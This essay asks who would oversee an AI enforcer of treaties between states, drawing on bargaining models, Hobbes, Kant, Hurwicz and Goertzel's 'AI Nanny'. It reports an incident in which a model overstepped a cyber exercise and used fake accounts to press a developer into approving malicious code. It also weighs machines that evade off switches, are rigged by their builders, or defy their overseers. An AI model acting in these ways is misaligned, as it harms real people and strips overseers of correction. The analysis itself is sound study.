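# Who Guards a Machine That Enforces Agreements Between States?

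## What a machine enforcer would do and why states might want one

The question "Who guards the guardians?" comes from the sixth *Satire* of Juvenal, a Roman poet of the late first and early second centuries. A husband's friends advise him to bolt his wife in and post guards. He answers that the guards need guarding too, because his wife plans ahead and will begin with them. In a longer version of the passage, which an Oxford undergraduate found in a manuscript in 1899, she sleeps with the guards in exchange for their silence about her affairs. Scholars still argue over whether Juvenal wrote the extra lines. In Plato's *Republic* (403e), written more than four centuries before the *Satire*, Socrates says that the guardians of an ideal city must not get drunk, and Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard.

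Later writers applied Juvenal's question to police forces, courts and armies. In this wide sense, a guardian is any person, institution or machine with the power to make others keep a rule. The newest candidate is a machine enforcer, an AI system that would detect, judge or punish breaches of an agreement between states. No such system exists, but people have begun to propose them seriously. A machine enforcer could be corrupted, as the husband's guards could, and rival states have far more money and skill to use for this than a Roman wife had.

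### Why agreements between states lack an enforcer

A court will punish a person who breaks a contract, but states that sign a treaty have no such court above them, or none with the force to make a great power obey. Political scientists call this condition anarchy, and *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) uses the word to mean that no authority can police agreements.

Suppose two neighbouring states, A and B, each spend a tenth of their income on arms against the other. If both disarmed, each would save that money and be no less safe. But if A disarms alone, B can attack it, and A can put little trust in B's promise not to attack once A can't fight back. So both stay armed. Each weapon that A buys for its own defence also makes B less safe, which gives B a reason to buy more. This is the security dilemma, and Fearon traces it to the lack of an enforcer, because with one, states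 could bind themselves to use their weapons only in defence.

An arms race can stop short of war, and Fearon thinks that most accounts of war don't explain why states fight rather than settle. Because war is destructive, two rational states should be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. One obstacle is private information. Each state knows more than its rival about its own strength and resolve, and gains by exaggerating both. The other is the commitment problem, in which both states prefer an available bargain to war but know that at least one of them will later have a reason to break it.

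*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) models this with two states, A and B, that divide a territory worth 1. If they fight, A takes everything with probability *p*, B takes everything with probability 1 − *p*, and the fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the value. A can then expect *p*(1 − *d*) from war and B can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These add up to 1 − *d*, so a peaceful division always leaves an extra *d* to share. For example, if *p* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.2, war is worth 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B, and both do better under any peaceful split that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68. They might settle in the middle, with 0.58 for A and 0.42 for B.

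Suppose that A is growing fast and that its chance of winning will be 0.9 by next year. War will then be worth 0.72 to A, so A will not accept 0.58, even if it has signed an agreement to do so. B can foresee this. It can hope to hold at most 0.28 next year, while a war today is worth 0.32 to it (leaving aside what B earns in the meantime). So B attacks now, and both states end up with less, on average, than the bargain would have given them. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power like this one lie behind preventive wars, pre-emptive strikes, and conflicts over places such as the Golan Heights, where holding the territory changes who would win the next war.

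The kind of machine that would help depends on which obstacle is at work. If states fight because they misjudge each other, a machine that gives them better information may be enough. Better information would not help B in the example, because B already knows exactly what A will do. B needs something that will still hold A to 0.58 after A has become strong. Powell reads the coming of war in 1939 in much the same way, with Britain moving towards fighting as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted.

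Advanced AI could make the shifts larger and quicker. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two obstacles to a race for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. It concludes that they create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state achieves superintelligence, and that the commitment problem is the larger obstacle. States might therefore want a machine enforcer partly because of the same technology that might make one possible.

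### Five tasks

"Enforcement" covers several jobs that different guardians could do. Suppose states A and B agree to keep no more than 100 missile launchers each.

1. Writing the rule. Somebody must fix the number and define a launcher.
2. Detecting a breach, for instance by finding a 101st launcher in satellite images.
3. Judging it. The object in the image may be a decoy, or a replacement for a launcher that A scrapped last week.
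4. Punishing it.
5. Amending the rule, once a new weapon has made the old definition useless.

A machine could take on any of these tasks, but some would require states to give up much more than others. Detection is the easiest to hand over, because AI is well suited to sifting images and sensor data, and people can check a reported launcher themselves before anyone acts. They cannot as easily find a launcher that the machine missed. Judging requires more trust than it seems to, because the judge has to make part of the rule when a case arises that the drafters did not foresee. Punishing requires control over something that states value, such as computing power or weapons. Whoever amends the rule can undo the other four tasks, so a state gives up more by losing its say in amendment than by letting a machine count its launchers.

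*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes that people write a rule now and leave the punishment to a superintelligence that does not exist yet. Manheim argues that any treaty on AI is open to defection because a state would gain enormously by being the first to build a well-behaved superintelligence. States should therefore agree publicly now that anyone who defects ought to lose more than they gained. If a state then defected and built a superintelligence, the agreement would give that system a clear indication of how to remedy the defection. This proposal needs no new machinery, but it would not deter anyone who expects the finished system to side with its builders.

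### Three proposals, from least power to most

Three fuller proposals give the machine progressively larger roles. No state has adopted any of them, and each depends on unfinished technical work.

The most modest proposal leaves every state in charge of its own machines. *Treaty-Following AI*, a law article, starts from AI agents, which take an instruction in ordinary language and pursue it by themselves over many steps. A treaty-following agent would carry out its government's orders unless the goal or a step towards it would breach a particular treaty the government had accepted, which the article calls an AI-guiding treaty. If the treaty protected power grids, for example, an agent ordered to break into a rival's grid would refuse. The agent would have to interpret the treaty to decide when to refuse, using either the general rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties or special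 rules written by the parties and backed by an arbitral body.

Governments might want a machine enforcer because it could protect their privacy. Ordinarily, to check that a rival's AI agents keep a treaty, inspectors would need to see the rival's instructions to them, and few states would allow that. An agent built to follow the treaty would need less monitoring. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that such agents could also help with two other problems: a leading state might later drop its promise to share the benefits of AI, and agents might look for loopholes whether or not they are told to. The idea has some precedent. AI companies already train models to follow written principles, and Scale AI has marketed a military model, Defense Llama, as having trained on material that includes the laws of war. Such training falls well short of ensuring that an agent would reliably refuse to break a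 treaty in a crisis, and the article argues for the design only if it proves technically and legally feasible.

Of the five tasks, a treaty-following agent only detects and judges breaches, and only in its own conduct. It punishes no one, and states still write and amend the treaty. This transfers little power, but it leaves a large gap, because A can switch off the restrained agents when it grows strong and run others. B therefore needs proof that A's ministries use the restrained version for everything that matters and will keep using it. The article describes its mechanism as verifiable, and the mechanism's value to B depends almost entirely on whether it is.

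*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes enforcing limits with a device sealed in with each AI chip, where the chip's owner cannot reach it. The proposal responds to the same problem of secrecy. Ideally, a neutral inspector would examine each state's AI work and report only whether it complied, but it is very hard to find or create a body that all the major powers would trust with that access. The device could instead confirm to a rival, for example, that a model took less than an agreed amount of computation to train, and reveal nothing more.

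States could also use the same device for enforcement, for example by setting it to block a very large training run until several governments had approved. Petrie and colleagues point out that this would work where threats fail, against terrorists who do not mind punishment and states powerful enough to disregard it, because the forbidden computation would not run. Their design leaves open who may set and change the rules, with options from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. That choice determines how much power the owner gives up. If the owner sets the rules, the device provides evidence that the owner can choose to present. Under a quorum, a state's own data centres could be bound by rules it had voted against. In either case the scheme covers only computing, so it would not help A and B with their launchers. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version can be built,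 but they list technical problems still to solve and expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

The third design would put a machine in control of the weapons. *Freeing Thucydides*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, is named after the "Thucydides trap", in which a declining power fights a rising one while it still can, as B does in the example above. The post, which is labeled speculative, credits Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, with the idea that AI could end such traps. It builds on Fearon and Powell, arguing that states fail to make bargains they would all prefer because they lack an enforcer that can punish defection and safely receive secrets. Some groups of states have created enforcers over themselves. The American states gave hard power, the capacity to compel by force, to a federal government, and the members of the European Union gave up some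 sovereignty. Rival great powers have never found an institution they would all trust as an enforcer. According to the post, an AI in control of weapons might qualify because it could plausibly come with strong guarantees that it would follow fixed rules indefinitely, which no human institution can offer.

Here the machine, or a group of machines, would do nearly everything. AI systems would negotiate the terms, and people would not need to follow the details so long as they trusted the negotiators. The post doesn't treat trust as a great obstacle, because it assumes that leaders will already rely on AI to run their armies and economies, and that those same systems will explain why the deal is better than the alternative. This is a reasonable forecast of how leaders might come to agree, but it gives no reason to think they would be right to, since a faulty AI adviser would explain the deal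 just as fluently. In the post's account, small agreements would then grow into larger ones until states had permanently ruled out using hard power.

One reader objected in the comments that rising stakes could just as well lead to war if states find the risk of losing intolerable before they reach a deal. The model above supports this objection, because A's growing strength both makes an enforcer valuable to B and gives B a reason to attack before the enforcer is ready.

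*Freeing Thucydides* acknowledges that inspecting an AI model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine what it does, does not by itself show how the model will behave. One party could subtly sabotage an AI that the rivals train together. Every mechanism for checking whether a party is keeping the agreement "is itself something that must be verified". The post argues that states can reach agreement without perfect verification, as long as they have enough of it. Rivals could train the enforcer jointly, inspect each other's models and hold the weights in joint custody. The post adds that large-scale concealment is hard, and that war may be so much worse than a settlement that states will accept some remaining doubt.

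A and B can calculate what counts as "enough". The bargain gives B 0.42 and war gives it 0.32. If a rigged enforcer would leave B with nothing, B should still sign as long as it puts the chance of rigging below about 24 percent, because 0.76 × 0.42 is roughly 0.32. For A, which compares 0.58 with 0.48, the limit is about 17 percent. These margins are generous, and a more destructive war would widen them, so the reply is stronger than it may sound. But it holds only if each state can estimate its own risk. B would do so by inspecting the enforcer with tools that A may have tampered with or that the enforcer's code may be able to fool, and B should trust a reading of 5 percent only as far as it has grounds to trust the tool.

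## The regress argument, premise by premise

B could check its inspection tool with a second tool, but then it would need grounds to trust the second one. This is the regress of guardians, the argument that every guardian needs a further guardian, without end. Five premises are enough to produce it:

1. A guardian able to enforce a rule is also able to abuse that ability.
2. Whoever can abuse power must have an overseer.
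3. An overseer able to correct a guardian can abuse its own power as well.
4. No one can oversee itself.
5. The number of guardians is finite.

Suppose that A and B set up a machine enforcer, an inspectorate to check it and a council to check the inspectorate. The inspectorate needs oversight because it could abuse its position, for instance by clearing an enforcer that it knows A has rigged. The council could abuse its position too, but it can't oversee itself and there is no fourth body. So either nobody watches the council or one of the other two bodies does, which makes the oversight circular. Even with a hundred bodies, the chain would have to end or repeat a member. Avoiding both outcomes requires showing that a premise is false.

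The five premises are consistent, since guardians who guard one another in a circle satisfy all of them. They seem to conflict only if one assumes that oversight runs from the top down, a sixth assumption that people rarely state. Premise 2 is a demand, while the other four are descriptions. An unguarded guardian fails to meet that demand but doesn't show that it is wrong, so anyone who accepts such a guardian still has to explain why the demand doesn't apply to it.

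### How far each premise holds

Premise 1, that the ability to enforce brings the ability to abuse, is hard to deny for anything with discretion. A system that can cut off the computing power of a state that cheats can also do this to an honest one. For a machine, "abuse" has to include abuse by others, because one state could turn the enforcer against another even if the machine had no aims of its own.

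Premise 2 moves from "could" to "must", yet people leave many trusted colleagues unwatched. *Fundamental theory of institutions* (Myerson 2009), a lecture in honour of the economist Leonid Hurwicz, uses a result by the economists Becker and Stigler to give a reason to accept the premise for self-interested guardians. To stay honest, an official must stand to lose at least the profit from abuse divided by the chance of discovery. If the official could sell a secret for $1 million with a 10 percent chance of discovery, keeping the job must be worth at least $10 million. At a 1 percent chance the figure is $100 million, and with no oversight no reward is large enough.

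The same lecture illustrates premise 3, that overseers can abuse their power too. Paying officials so well is expensive, so Becker and Stigler proposed recovering the cost by having each official post a bond on taking office and get it back on retiring with a clean record. But whoever controls the appointments then gains by convicting honest officials and selling their posts again.

Premise 3 does not imply that each overseer is as dangerous as the guardian below it. An auditor who can only publish reports can do less harm than the ministry being audited. *Guarding the Guardians* (Lie-Panis, 2026) describes institutions as tools that amplify people's existing capacity to cooperate, with one layer of accountability supporting the next. On this view, a modest amount of trust at the base can support a good deal more trust above it. Lie-Panis adds that institutions can't create the capacity to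 cooperate, which depends on material security and social capital. Rival states have little social capital between them, so their shared institutions would have less to amplify.

Premise 4 is less obvious for machines than it looks. If a second copy of the enforcer's model checks the first, it is unclear whether the enforcer has an overseer or is overseeing itself. As for premise 5, software is easy to copy, so machines could make guardians far more numerous, but even a very long chain of them has a last member.

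### Hobbes and Kant

Thomas Hobbes used the regress to defend unlimited government. In *Leviathan* (1651), he lists doctrines that destroy a state, the fourth of which is that the sovereign is subject to the civil laws. Hobbes replies that the sovereign makes those laws, so he would be subject only to himself, which is no subjection at all. Putting the laws above him would require a judge over him and a power to punish him, and this would create a new sovereign. By the same reasoning, a third would be needed to punish the second, "and so continually without end". Hobbes concludes that the first sovereign must be a guardian whom no one else oversees.

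The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes’s Moral and Political Philosophy* describes a dilemma for the idea of a high court that decides when the sovereign has gone too far. If the court's authority has limits, people can accuse it of overstepping them, and the regress continues. If its authority has no limits, absolute power has only moved from the sovereign to the court.

Hobbes grants that sovereigns may do wicked things, and only denies that their subjects can call these unjust, because the subjects have authorised whatever the sovereign does. He therefore accepts premise 1 but rejects premise 2. His reason is that a quarrel between a sovereign and his subjects, with no judge between them, "returns to the sword", and he thought almost any government better than civil war. That comparison might come out differently for a machine. Hobbes's subjects owe obedience only while the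 sovereign can protect them, and can seek protection elsewhere once he can't. Under the permanent settlement that *Freeing Thucydides* imagines, states would have nowhere else to seek it.

Hobbes also held that sovereigns have no court between them except conscience. By his reasoning, a machine with the power to judge and punish A and B would be their new sovereign, whatever the treaty called it. If A and B could overrule the machine, they would still be sovereign, and B would again be relying on A's promise. This dilemma assumes that final power can't be divided. *Locating Sovereignty in Systems of Divided and Limited Government* argues that a divided system may escape the dilemma if definite rules govern the whole.

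Immanuel Kant drew a different lesson in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784). Its Sixth Thesis argues that people want a law that limits everyone but are tempted to exempt themselves from it, so they need a master who can force them to obey. But the master must also be human, so he needs a master too. Electing a group of masters doesn't help, because each of them will also abuse his freedom if nobody stands above him. Kant concludes that a complete solution is impossible, since people are made of wood too crooked for building anything perfectly straight. The best attempt would need a correct idea of a constitution, long experience and a good will, and he expected these to come together very late, if ever.

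Hobbes thought the endless chain absurd and refused to put a judge over the sovereign, while Kant thought that the sovereign does need a judge and that no government will therefore be perfectly just. Yet nine years later, in the section of *Theory and Practice* headed "Against Hobbes", Kant used the regress as Hobbes had. He wrote that if others could coerce the head of state, that person would not be the head, and the chain of subordination would go up forever. Kant's two positions are compatible, because a legal system can settle whose decisions are final without giving anyone grounds to think those decisions will be just. A treaty between A and B could likewise make a machine enforcer's verdicts final, but B would be no safer if A had rigged the machine.

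Kant's Seventh Thesis extends the problem to states, which he thought would have to leave their lawless condition for a league with common laws and a united power to enforce them. Fang (2024) argues in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* that Kant nevertheless rejected a world state in practice because it would be more prone to despotism than individual states. Kant hoped that public participation and debate could work against despotism within a state, but the affairs of a world state would be too distant from people's lives for this. An enforcer whose terms only AI systems understood in detail would be even more distant. Kant's regress depends on the master being human, so it might not apply to a machine. A machine might lack the human faults that make a master need a master, but people would still have to build it and judge whether it lacked them.

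### Who can stop the guardian, and who can tell?

Hobbes's argument mentions both a judge above the sovereign and a power to punish him. The word "guard" covers both, though they serve different needs. The regress of power concerns who can stop a guardian, while the regress of knowledge concerns who can tell whether the guardian is faithful, and solving one does not necessarily solve the other.

Suppose the machine enforcer counts launchers and cuts off computing power to any state with more than 100, and that states A and B each hold a switch that turns the machine off. The machine reports a 101st launcher in A and begins to cut A's computing power. A replies that the object is a decoy and that B has corrupted the machine. A can switch the machine off, but that won't show whether the report was true. If A may do this whenever it disputes a report, the limit binds A only as long as A agrees.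 If A may do it only when the machine is at fault, someone has to find out whether it is.

If the switches are removed, both states could still have a complete and accurate record of everything the machine sees and does. Suppose B reads it and discovers that the machine has been ignoring 40 launchers in A. B now knows exactly how the machine has failed but cannot correct it. As in Powell's model, better information alone doesn't help B.

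Myerson describes a model that includes both problems and gives each its own payoff. A ruler appoints a governor to a distant province. The ruler can't see whether she governs honestly, only whether crises occur. Crises come at an average rate of *α* a year if she is honest and a higher rate, *β*, if she is corrupt. Corruption earns her a hidden income of *γ* a year. She could also rebel openly, which would be worth *D* to her. The ruler controls her by promising future rewards and reducing them after each crisis.

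Corruption causes *β* − *α* extra crises a year, so she must lose *γ*/(*β* − *α*) in each crisis to cancel the hidden income. To prevent rebellion, her promised rewards must still be worth at least *D* after that loss, so they must be worth at least *D* + *γ*/(*β* − *α*) before any crisis. If *γ* = 6, *α* = 1, *β* = 3 and *D* = 20, she must lose 3 in each crisis and have at least 23 to look forward to beforehand. If the ruler built a fortress that made rebellion hopeless, *D* would fall to zero, but she would still need to have 3 to lose, to discourage hidden corruption. If he hired a perfect spy instead, that 3 would be unnecessary, but her rewards would still have to be worth at least 20 to prevent rebellion.

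The ruler can manage the governor this way because the governor wants the rewards. Designers of a machine enforcer can't assume it will want anything they could promise or withhold. If it doesn't, they will need other ways to guard against both dangers.

### Hurwicz's two games

Hurwicz shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for work on mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that lead self-interested people to a desired result. His prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), is about why anyone would follow the rules once they exist, a question that such work often leaves out.

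Hurwicz distinguishes the legal game, which contains only the moves that the rules allow, from the true game, which contains every move that the players can actually make. Myerson's example is chess, where either player could grab the other's king. The rules of chess don't provide for this, and players don't do it because it would harm their reputations outside the game.

Economists often look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Hurwicz rejects the view, held by some, that an equilibrium enforces itself because nobody has a reason to leave it. Economists normally consider only legal moves when they calculate an equilibrium, and a player who can't gain from any of those may still gain from an illegal one. They also assume that the machinery needed to produce the stated results exists, such as a body that collects the fines.

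The launcher agreement shows how this produces a regress. In the legal game, A and B may each hold up to 100 launchers. If more is always better for the holder, both choose 100, and neither can gain by changing its number alone. In the true game, A can also hide 50 more. Suppose, using invented figures, that A gets 10 if both states comply and 13 if it hides launchers while B complies. If a machine enforcer catches half of all cheating and imposes a loss of 8, A's expected payoff from cheating falls to 13 − 0.5 × 8 = 9, so A does better to comply.

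But the enforcer also gives A a new illegal move, tampering with the enforcer. If tampering reduces A's payoff by 1 and cuts the chance of detection to one in ten, A can expect 13 − 0.1 × 8 − 1 = 11.2 from cheating, which is more than it gets from complying. A second guardian could protect the enforcer, but A could then try to corrupt that guardian. Each new guardian makes some illegal moves less attractive and adds others, and the regress stops only when none of the added moves would leave A better off than complying.

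Hurwicz considers a strict test of successful enforcement, under which every illegal move must be worse than some legal one whatever the other players do. He finds it too demanding, because a normally law-abiding player may have no reason to obey when everyone else is cheating. Myerson proposes a weaker test, under which obeying has to be the better choice only when everyone else obeys. Suppose there is no tampering. If B complies, A gets 10 by complying and 9 by hiding launchers, but if B hides launchers, A gets 5 by complying and 6 by hiding some too. The agreement then passes the weaker test but fails the strict one. It will hold as long as each state expects the other to comply, but a convincing rumour of cheating could make it collapse even if the enforcer worked exactly as before.

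The weaker test allows the regress to end without anyone at the top. Many different sets of rules could pass it in the same circumstances, and Myerson argues that culture, tradition and shared expectations decide which set a society follows. He points out that a constitution is writing on old parchment, and that anyone could write a different one. People who act on the rival version risk punishment because officials and citizens expect one another to uphold the first. Those officials are also players in the true game. If they too do best by keeping the rules while others keep them, the arrangement is self-enforcing and needs no outside enforcer. Such expectations have grown up within countries over generations, but A and B are enemies and would have to create them.

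### Which premise each way out denies

Hurwicz admits that Juvenal's question seems to call for an infinite supply of guardians, and that even guardians who watch several others at once may run out of capacity. He also observes that many rules are in fact fairly well enforced, so the regress must often end somewhere. His lecture suggests several ways in which it might:

- A mechanical device can enforce a rule without a human guard, like the spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit.
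- Some guardians, whom Hurwicz calls "intervenors", favour the rules themselves and have enough power or standing to keep lesser guardians honest.
- Voters can remove elected supervisors who let the officials below them become corrupt.
- Three guards can watch one another in a circle, so that none of them is at the top.

The table matches these to the premises, along with three further proposals that people might apply to a machine enforcer.

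| Way out | What it denies | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical device | Premise 1: it can enforce but has no discretion to abuse | Someone to build it, set it and maintain it |
| Guardian who favours the rules | Premise 2: it could abuse power but needs no overseer | A way to tell it from a pretender |
| Voters, or states with the power to overrule | Premise 3: they can correct a guardian but have little to gain from abusing this | Evidence of wrongdoing, and enough force to make removal stick |
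| Circle of mutual checks | None of the five, only the assumption that oversight runs one way | Members who don't collude |
| Further layers of oversight | Premise 3, in part: each overseer has less power to abuse than the one below | A top layer safe enough to leave unguarded |
| Separation of powers, which gives rule-making, judging and enforcing to different bodies | Premise 1: no single body can do enough alone to abuse its power | Bodies that stay independent |
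| Each state's own inspection | None: it addresses the regress of knowledge | Power to act on what the inspectors find |

Hurwicz calls mechanical devices perhaps the least important item on his list, but they matter much more for machines. The sealed chip device that Petrie and colleagues propose resembles the spikes in the car park. Spikes have no discretion because their task is so simple, but a machine that must decide whether an object is a launcher or a decoy has a good deal of discretion, and premise 1 applies to it again. The owner of the spikes can also remove them, and the same would be true of the chip device if its owner could set the rules.

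Voters don't fit neatly into one row. Hurwicz places them above all the other guardians, but he also notes that the lowest guardians have authority over them, as the police do over citizens. The arrangement is partly circular, and it fails if the police can intimidate the voters who are meant to dismiss the police's supervisors. A machine enforcer that controlled states' computing power or weapons would likewise be able to intimidate the governments meant to overrule it.

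Hurwicz argues that a chain of guardians can also end with someone who is neither virtuous nor elected. In one of his examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Higher judicial officials then set up a sting and had the corrupt members arrested. Hurwicz thinks it reasonable to believe that these officials acted from self-interest, since the case advanced their careers and protected them from blame. They could have taken a share too, but exposing the scheme benefited them more. That benefit depended on someone being able to promote them. A and B would have to find as strong an incentive to be honest for the last guardian in their own chain.

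## A last guardian that needs no guard

If the last guardian were good enough to do its duty without an incentive, it would refute premise 2, that everyone who can abuse power needs an overseer. But it is hard to get such a guardian and to know that one has succeeded.

### Plato's guardians and Locke's lions

Glaucon thought it absurd for a guardian to need a guard, and much of the *Republic* explains how a city could raise guardians who don't. The founders choose them by watching children at tasks that tend to make people forget their duty, then exposing them to frights and pleasures, as a goldsmith tests gold in fire. The candidates also receive a long education in poetry, music and physical training. Those who pass may not own anything beyond necessities or touch gold or silver. They eat together and live in houses that anyone may enter. Plato later adds that a city is governed best when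 its rulers are those least eager to rule.

Socrates adds a ban on property to the guardians' education as a further safeguard. Bad guardians, he says, would be like sheepdogs that hunger or bad habits have turned into wolves. When Glaucon replies that these guardians have been well brought up, Socrates answers that they shouldn't be too sure of that (416b). Even with both safeguards, the city decays in Book VIII. The rulers, though wise, miscalculate the right times for breeding, a worse generation takes over, and the guardians end up dividing the land and enslaving the people they used to protect. In the *Laws*, a later dialogue, Plato appoints auditors to examine the city's officials and lets anyone prosecute an auditor who turns out badly. By then he no longer expected a city to find people who could be trusted to rule unchecked.

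John Locke's *Second Treatise of Civil Government* (1690) argues against a ruler who settles every quarrel among his subjects and answers to nobody. Locke grants that such a ruler will provide courts and stop his subjects from hurting one another, but says any owner does as much for his working animals, because he profits from them. Subjects who ask what protects them from the ruler are told that even asking deserves death. Locke writes in section 93 that people who would agree to this take care to avoid polecats and foxes but "think it safety, to be devoured by lions".

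Locke has two arguments against absolute rule, and a machine might escape only the first. The first is that power doesn't improve anyone's character, so a man who would have been insolent in the woods of America will be no better on a throne, with learned men to justify him and a sword to silence critics. The second is that people leave the state of nature by accepting a common judge, and an absolute ruler has no judge in common with his subjects. He and his subjects are therefore still in the state of nature, except that the subjects have lost the liberty to defend themselves. This argument would apply whatever the ruler's character. If A and B could not appeal against a machine enforcer, they would have a judge for disputes with each other but none for disputes with the machine.

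Whether that is a bad bargain depends on how likely the guardian is to abuse its power and how much harm the parties would do to each other without it. Hobbes feared that harm more than Locke did, and his fear looks more reasonable when the parties are states with nuclear weapons.

### Must the master be human?

Kant's master needs a master because he is human and will exempt himself from the law if he can. Plato had already imagined a solution in a myth in the *Laws* (713c–e). The god Cronus knows that no human can hold unaccountable power without becoming arrogant and unjust, so he puts spirits in charge of cities, much as people put herdsmen rather than oxen in charge of oxen. A machine is the first candidate for the spirits' role that people could build.

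A machine has real advantages as the last guardian. It has no family to enrich and no use for a palace, so it meets Plato's property rules from the start. Its builders don't have to give it the taste for rank that evolution gave people. A and B could study one copy for years and then install exactly that copy, whereas one human judge's honesty is little evidence of the next judge's. They could test it in ten thousand simulated crises, changing one detail each time, and it wouldn't have to remember any of them. If experience or manipulation altered it, they could restore the version they had approved from a stored file, which isn't subject to the decay that ruins Plato's city in Book VIII.

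But each of these advantages depends on people. Somebody chooses the training data, writes the simulated crises and decides which file counts as the approved version. Freezing the machine doesn't remove their influence, since they have already done their work, and it makes their mistakes permanent. Leaving it open to updates makes whoever can install the next version its guardian. States would need updates sooner or later, whenever they amended the rule.

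The machine may also have aims that nobody chose. Training adjusts a model's weights until its outputs score well, which can produce habits that nobody expected. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, raised the company's estimate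 of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

The model in this incident seems to have pursued its assigned goal with no regard for the limits of the task. None of this shows that it was seeking power, but the same behavior would be dangerous in an enforcer, which might break into B's military command network to look for hidden launchers.

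*First human upload as AI Nanny* suggests avoiding alien aims by giving the job to a person's mind copied into a computer, partly because it would differ less from the people it watches. Kant's difficulty would still apply in full, since the master would again be human, and this master would also be hard to kill.

### The robot police and the AI Nanny

In Robert Wise's film *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), a visitor named Klaatu lands in Washington with a robot, Gort. At the end, he explains that the planets he represents created a race of robots to police them. They gave the robots absolute power in matters of aggression and cannot take it back. The robots act automatically at the first sign of violence, and the penalty is too terrible to risk. Klaatu doesn't claim the system is perfect, but he says it works and that Earth can join it or face destruction.

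A power that nobody can revoke would solve the commitment problem, because no planet could become strong enough to break its promises. Klaatu's only evidence that the robots judge aggression correctly is that his planets have lived in peace. The plot also undercuts his speech. After soldiers shoot Klaatu dead, Gort begins to kill, and a woman stops the robot with three words Klaatu had taught her. Somebody chose those words, and anyone who knows them holds part of the power the planets are supposed to have given away. In Harry Bates's "Farewell to the Master" (1940), the story on which the film is based, by contrast, a reporter takes the robot for the visitor's servant and learns on the last page that it is the master.

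Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, has seriously proposed something similar. His magazine article *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) sketches an "AI Nanny" somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps as far above them as they are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge force of robots. It would hold back dangerous technologies while people worked out how to bring about a good "Singularity", the arrival of superintelligence. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly raising its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew beforehand. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI. A 2012 journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allows for a Nanny that prevents the Singularity permanently.

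Goertzel answers the argument from character by calling the corrupting effect of power a fact about human psychology, "not a general law of intelligent systems". He adds that a machine built to pursue certain goals has no reason to swap them for selfish ones. This is a fair reply to Kant. He is less convincing on Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel calls the argument mainly evolutionary and thinks it applies only to machines competing with rough equals. But Omohundro's reasoning does not depend on rivals, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption. In Goertzel's own design, the Nanny must also prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its goals, which would include an off switch. And an enforcer between A and B would have rivals, because each state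 would have its own capable AI systems.

The promise to leave has a similar weakness. A human nanny leaves when the children grow up, and their parents can dismiss her if she won't, but nobody could dismiss this one. It would decide for itself what a majority would oppose, and whether a critic had shown that it was misreading its instructions. Goertzel grants that it might also misread the instruction to listen to critics, and says the real question is whether the alternatives are any better.

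Goertzel also considers the builders, who might secretly program the Nanny to obey them alone. He expects fear to restrain them, since others might capture and torture them for the password. An open, international project would reduce the danger further. Fear of kidnappers might restrain a small company, but it would hardly restrain state A, which can protect its engineers. Goertzel then asks what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw just after the Nanny had started work, when nobody could undo the mistake, and answers only "Oops."

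According to the Alignment Forum's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making a Nanny AI safe would require solving most or all of the problems of making a fully friendly superintelligence. Goertzel's case depends on the Nanny being much easier to build, because it is meant to buy time to build the superintelligence. The objection is weaker against a modest enforcer, such as a machine that only counts launchers. That machine doesn't need a view on what is good for humanity, although it still has to report honestly.

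### The obedient guardian and the principled one

Suppose the council overseeing the enforcer orders it to stop counting A's launchers for a month. An obedient machine complies. If A has bribed the council, B is now unprotected, and the council itself needs a guard. A principled machine refuses an order it judges to be wrong. This protects B from a corrupt council, but the council cannot correct the machine if its judgement is faulty, so B would have to trust the machine outright.

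Better engineering doesn't remove this dilemma. Making the machine obey more reliably increases the importance of who gives the orders, and making it resist bad orders more firmly increases the importance of how it identifies them.

Invented numbers can illustrate how good a principled machine would have to be. Suppose that defying the council prevents a harm of 1 when the machine is right and, because the machine controls weapons, causes a harm of 9 when it is wrong. If the machine is right in a fraction *p* of its disputes with the council, defiance reduces harm on average only when *p* × 1 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 9, which means that *p* must exceed 0.9. A machine that is right in 99 percent of all cases can still fall short of this, because disputes are not typical cases. If the machine and the council each get 1 yes-or-no ruling in 100 wrong, independently, they will disagree in about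 2 cases out of 100, and the machine will be right in only half of those. To be right in nine disputes out of ten, it would have to err about one-ninth as often as the council.

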